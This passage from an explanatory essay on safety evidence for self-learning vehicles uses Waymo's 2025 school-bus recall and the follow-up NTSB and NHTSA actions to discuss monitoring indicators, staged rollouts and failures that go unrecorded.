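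Grouping cars by their learned weights works badly for a network with 10,000 weights, because no two cars will have the same values. The maker could instead run a copy of each network on the same thousand test situations and group cars that give similar answers. But two networks can give the same answers on every test and still give different answers on a wet bend that the tests left out. Operating data from one car is therefore weaker safety evidence for another when the cars have more freedom to learn.

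### Waymo's recall over school buses

Waymo's December 2025 recall is a useful test of these ideas because regulators have published many of the details. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, since children may be crossing the road. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove on too early.

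NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. The software already had features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off.

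By July, Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles of driving, as NHTSA noted when it opened its investigation. That record did not help predict the new behaviour, because earlier versions had not behaved this way. A reviewer who looked only at the school-bus features would have missed the change, which was in a different part of the software. A 1% allowance would have been too generous for this kind of update.

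Monitoring picked up the first known event fairly quickly, on 22 September, about a week after Waymo had deployed the release broadly. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo then installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported, the fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known event and the last installation.

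The results after the correction are harder to judge. Austin's school district counted 19 violations. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer complained that five came after Waymo's 5 November letter offering reassurance about software updates. Installation of the updates began only that day, so some of those cars may still have had the old software.

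*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and there was no crash.

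The choice of claim determines which events an indicator counts. Here, an indicator for the broader claim that cars stay stopped until the bus retracts its arm would have counted the January event, which an indicator for the original fault, cars moving off because they calculate that they are blocking the bus, would have missed. The safety case therefore has to cover the remote assistants as well as the software, and someone has to measure how often the assistants are wrong.

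In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports.

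The statement that most incidents came after the correction does not show whether it helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the query came almost a year after its replacement. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 40 in the next ten. Two thirds would have happened after the correction, even though the monthly number had fallen from ten to four. A proper comparison of the versions requires the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus in each period. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's filing withholds even the total number of incidents as confidential. Outsiders therefore can't make this comparison.

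To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need a representative record of about 3,000 encounters without a violation. The January event shows that the correction did not eliminate violations, but not how common they remained.

### Exposure, missing records and unforeseen hazards

Critics object that this approach tests unproven systems on the public. If the distance-keeping controller's software had a true failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a million cars would have about nine failures on public roads in 90 days.

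A maker can limit the risk of gathering evidence from operation, but not remove it. It can run a new braking model in the background and compare its predictions with real stops while the old model still controls the car. It can also release an update to a small part of the fleet and expand only while no failures occur, as Bishop and colleagues propose. They calculate that a maker with 90% justified confidence in a program accepts a risk of at most 2.6% each time it doubles the hours already driven. Frequent updates make this approach harder, because every new version has to start with a small group again.

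If a hazard appears, the maker can restrict operation before it has a remedy. When Waymo's cars were at risk of driving into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. All affected cars had this interim change by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. NHTSA also reports that, after a separate problem with closed construction zones, Waymo restricted motorway driving while it worked on the software. A robotaxi company can impose such limits quickly because it owns the cars, whereas a carmaker would have to switch off a function that customers have paid for.

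A more serious objection is that many failures go unrecorded. People report crashes, but they seldom report a car that braked half a second late and stopped a metre short of a collision. Automatic indicators help, and Waymo found its first school-bus event in its own data, without having received a citation. But the system that misjudged a situation may also fail to record it correctly. In the January incident, a remote assistant told the car that there was no active school bus. Video documented the mistake independently, and the bus had its own stop-arm cameras. Makers therefore need outside sources, such as complaints, police records and other road users' cameras, to estimate how many failures their indicators miss.

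Overall crash figures cannot fill this gap. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. This can be true even if the fleet has become worse at one task. Encounters with school buses are a tiny part of all driving, so a growing danger to children near the buses could take a long time to show in the total.

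Indicators also tend to cover only problems that somebody has already thought of. A maker that had never considered remote assistants' mistakes would have no threshold for them. Broad indicators, such as unexplained hard braking, complaints per thousand journeys or a growing difference between what the software predicted and what happened, are a partial solution. They produce many harmless alarms that people have to review, and they detect a problem only after something has gone wrong and left a trace. If ten thousand cars have learned to expect too much grip on a new type of road surface, every indicator will look normal until one of the cars has to brake hard on it.
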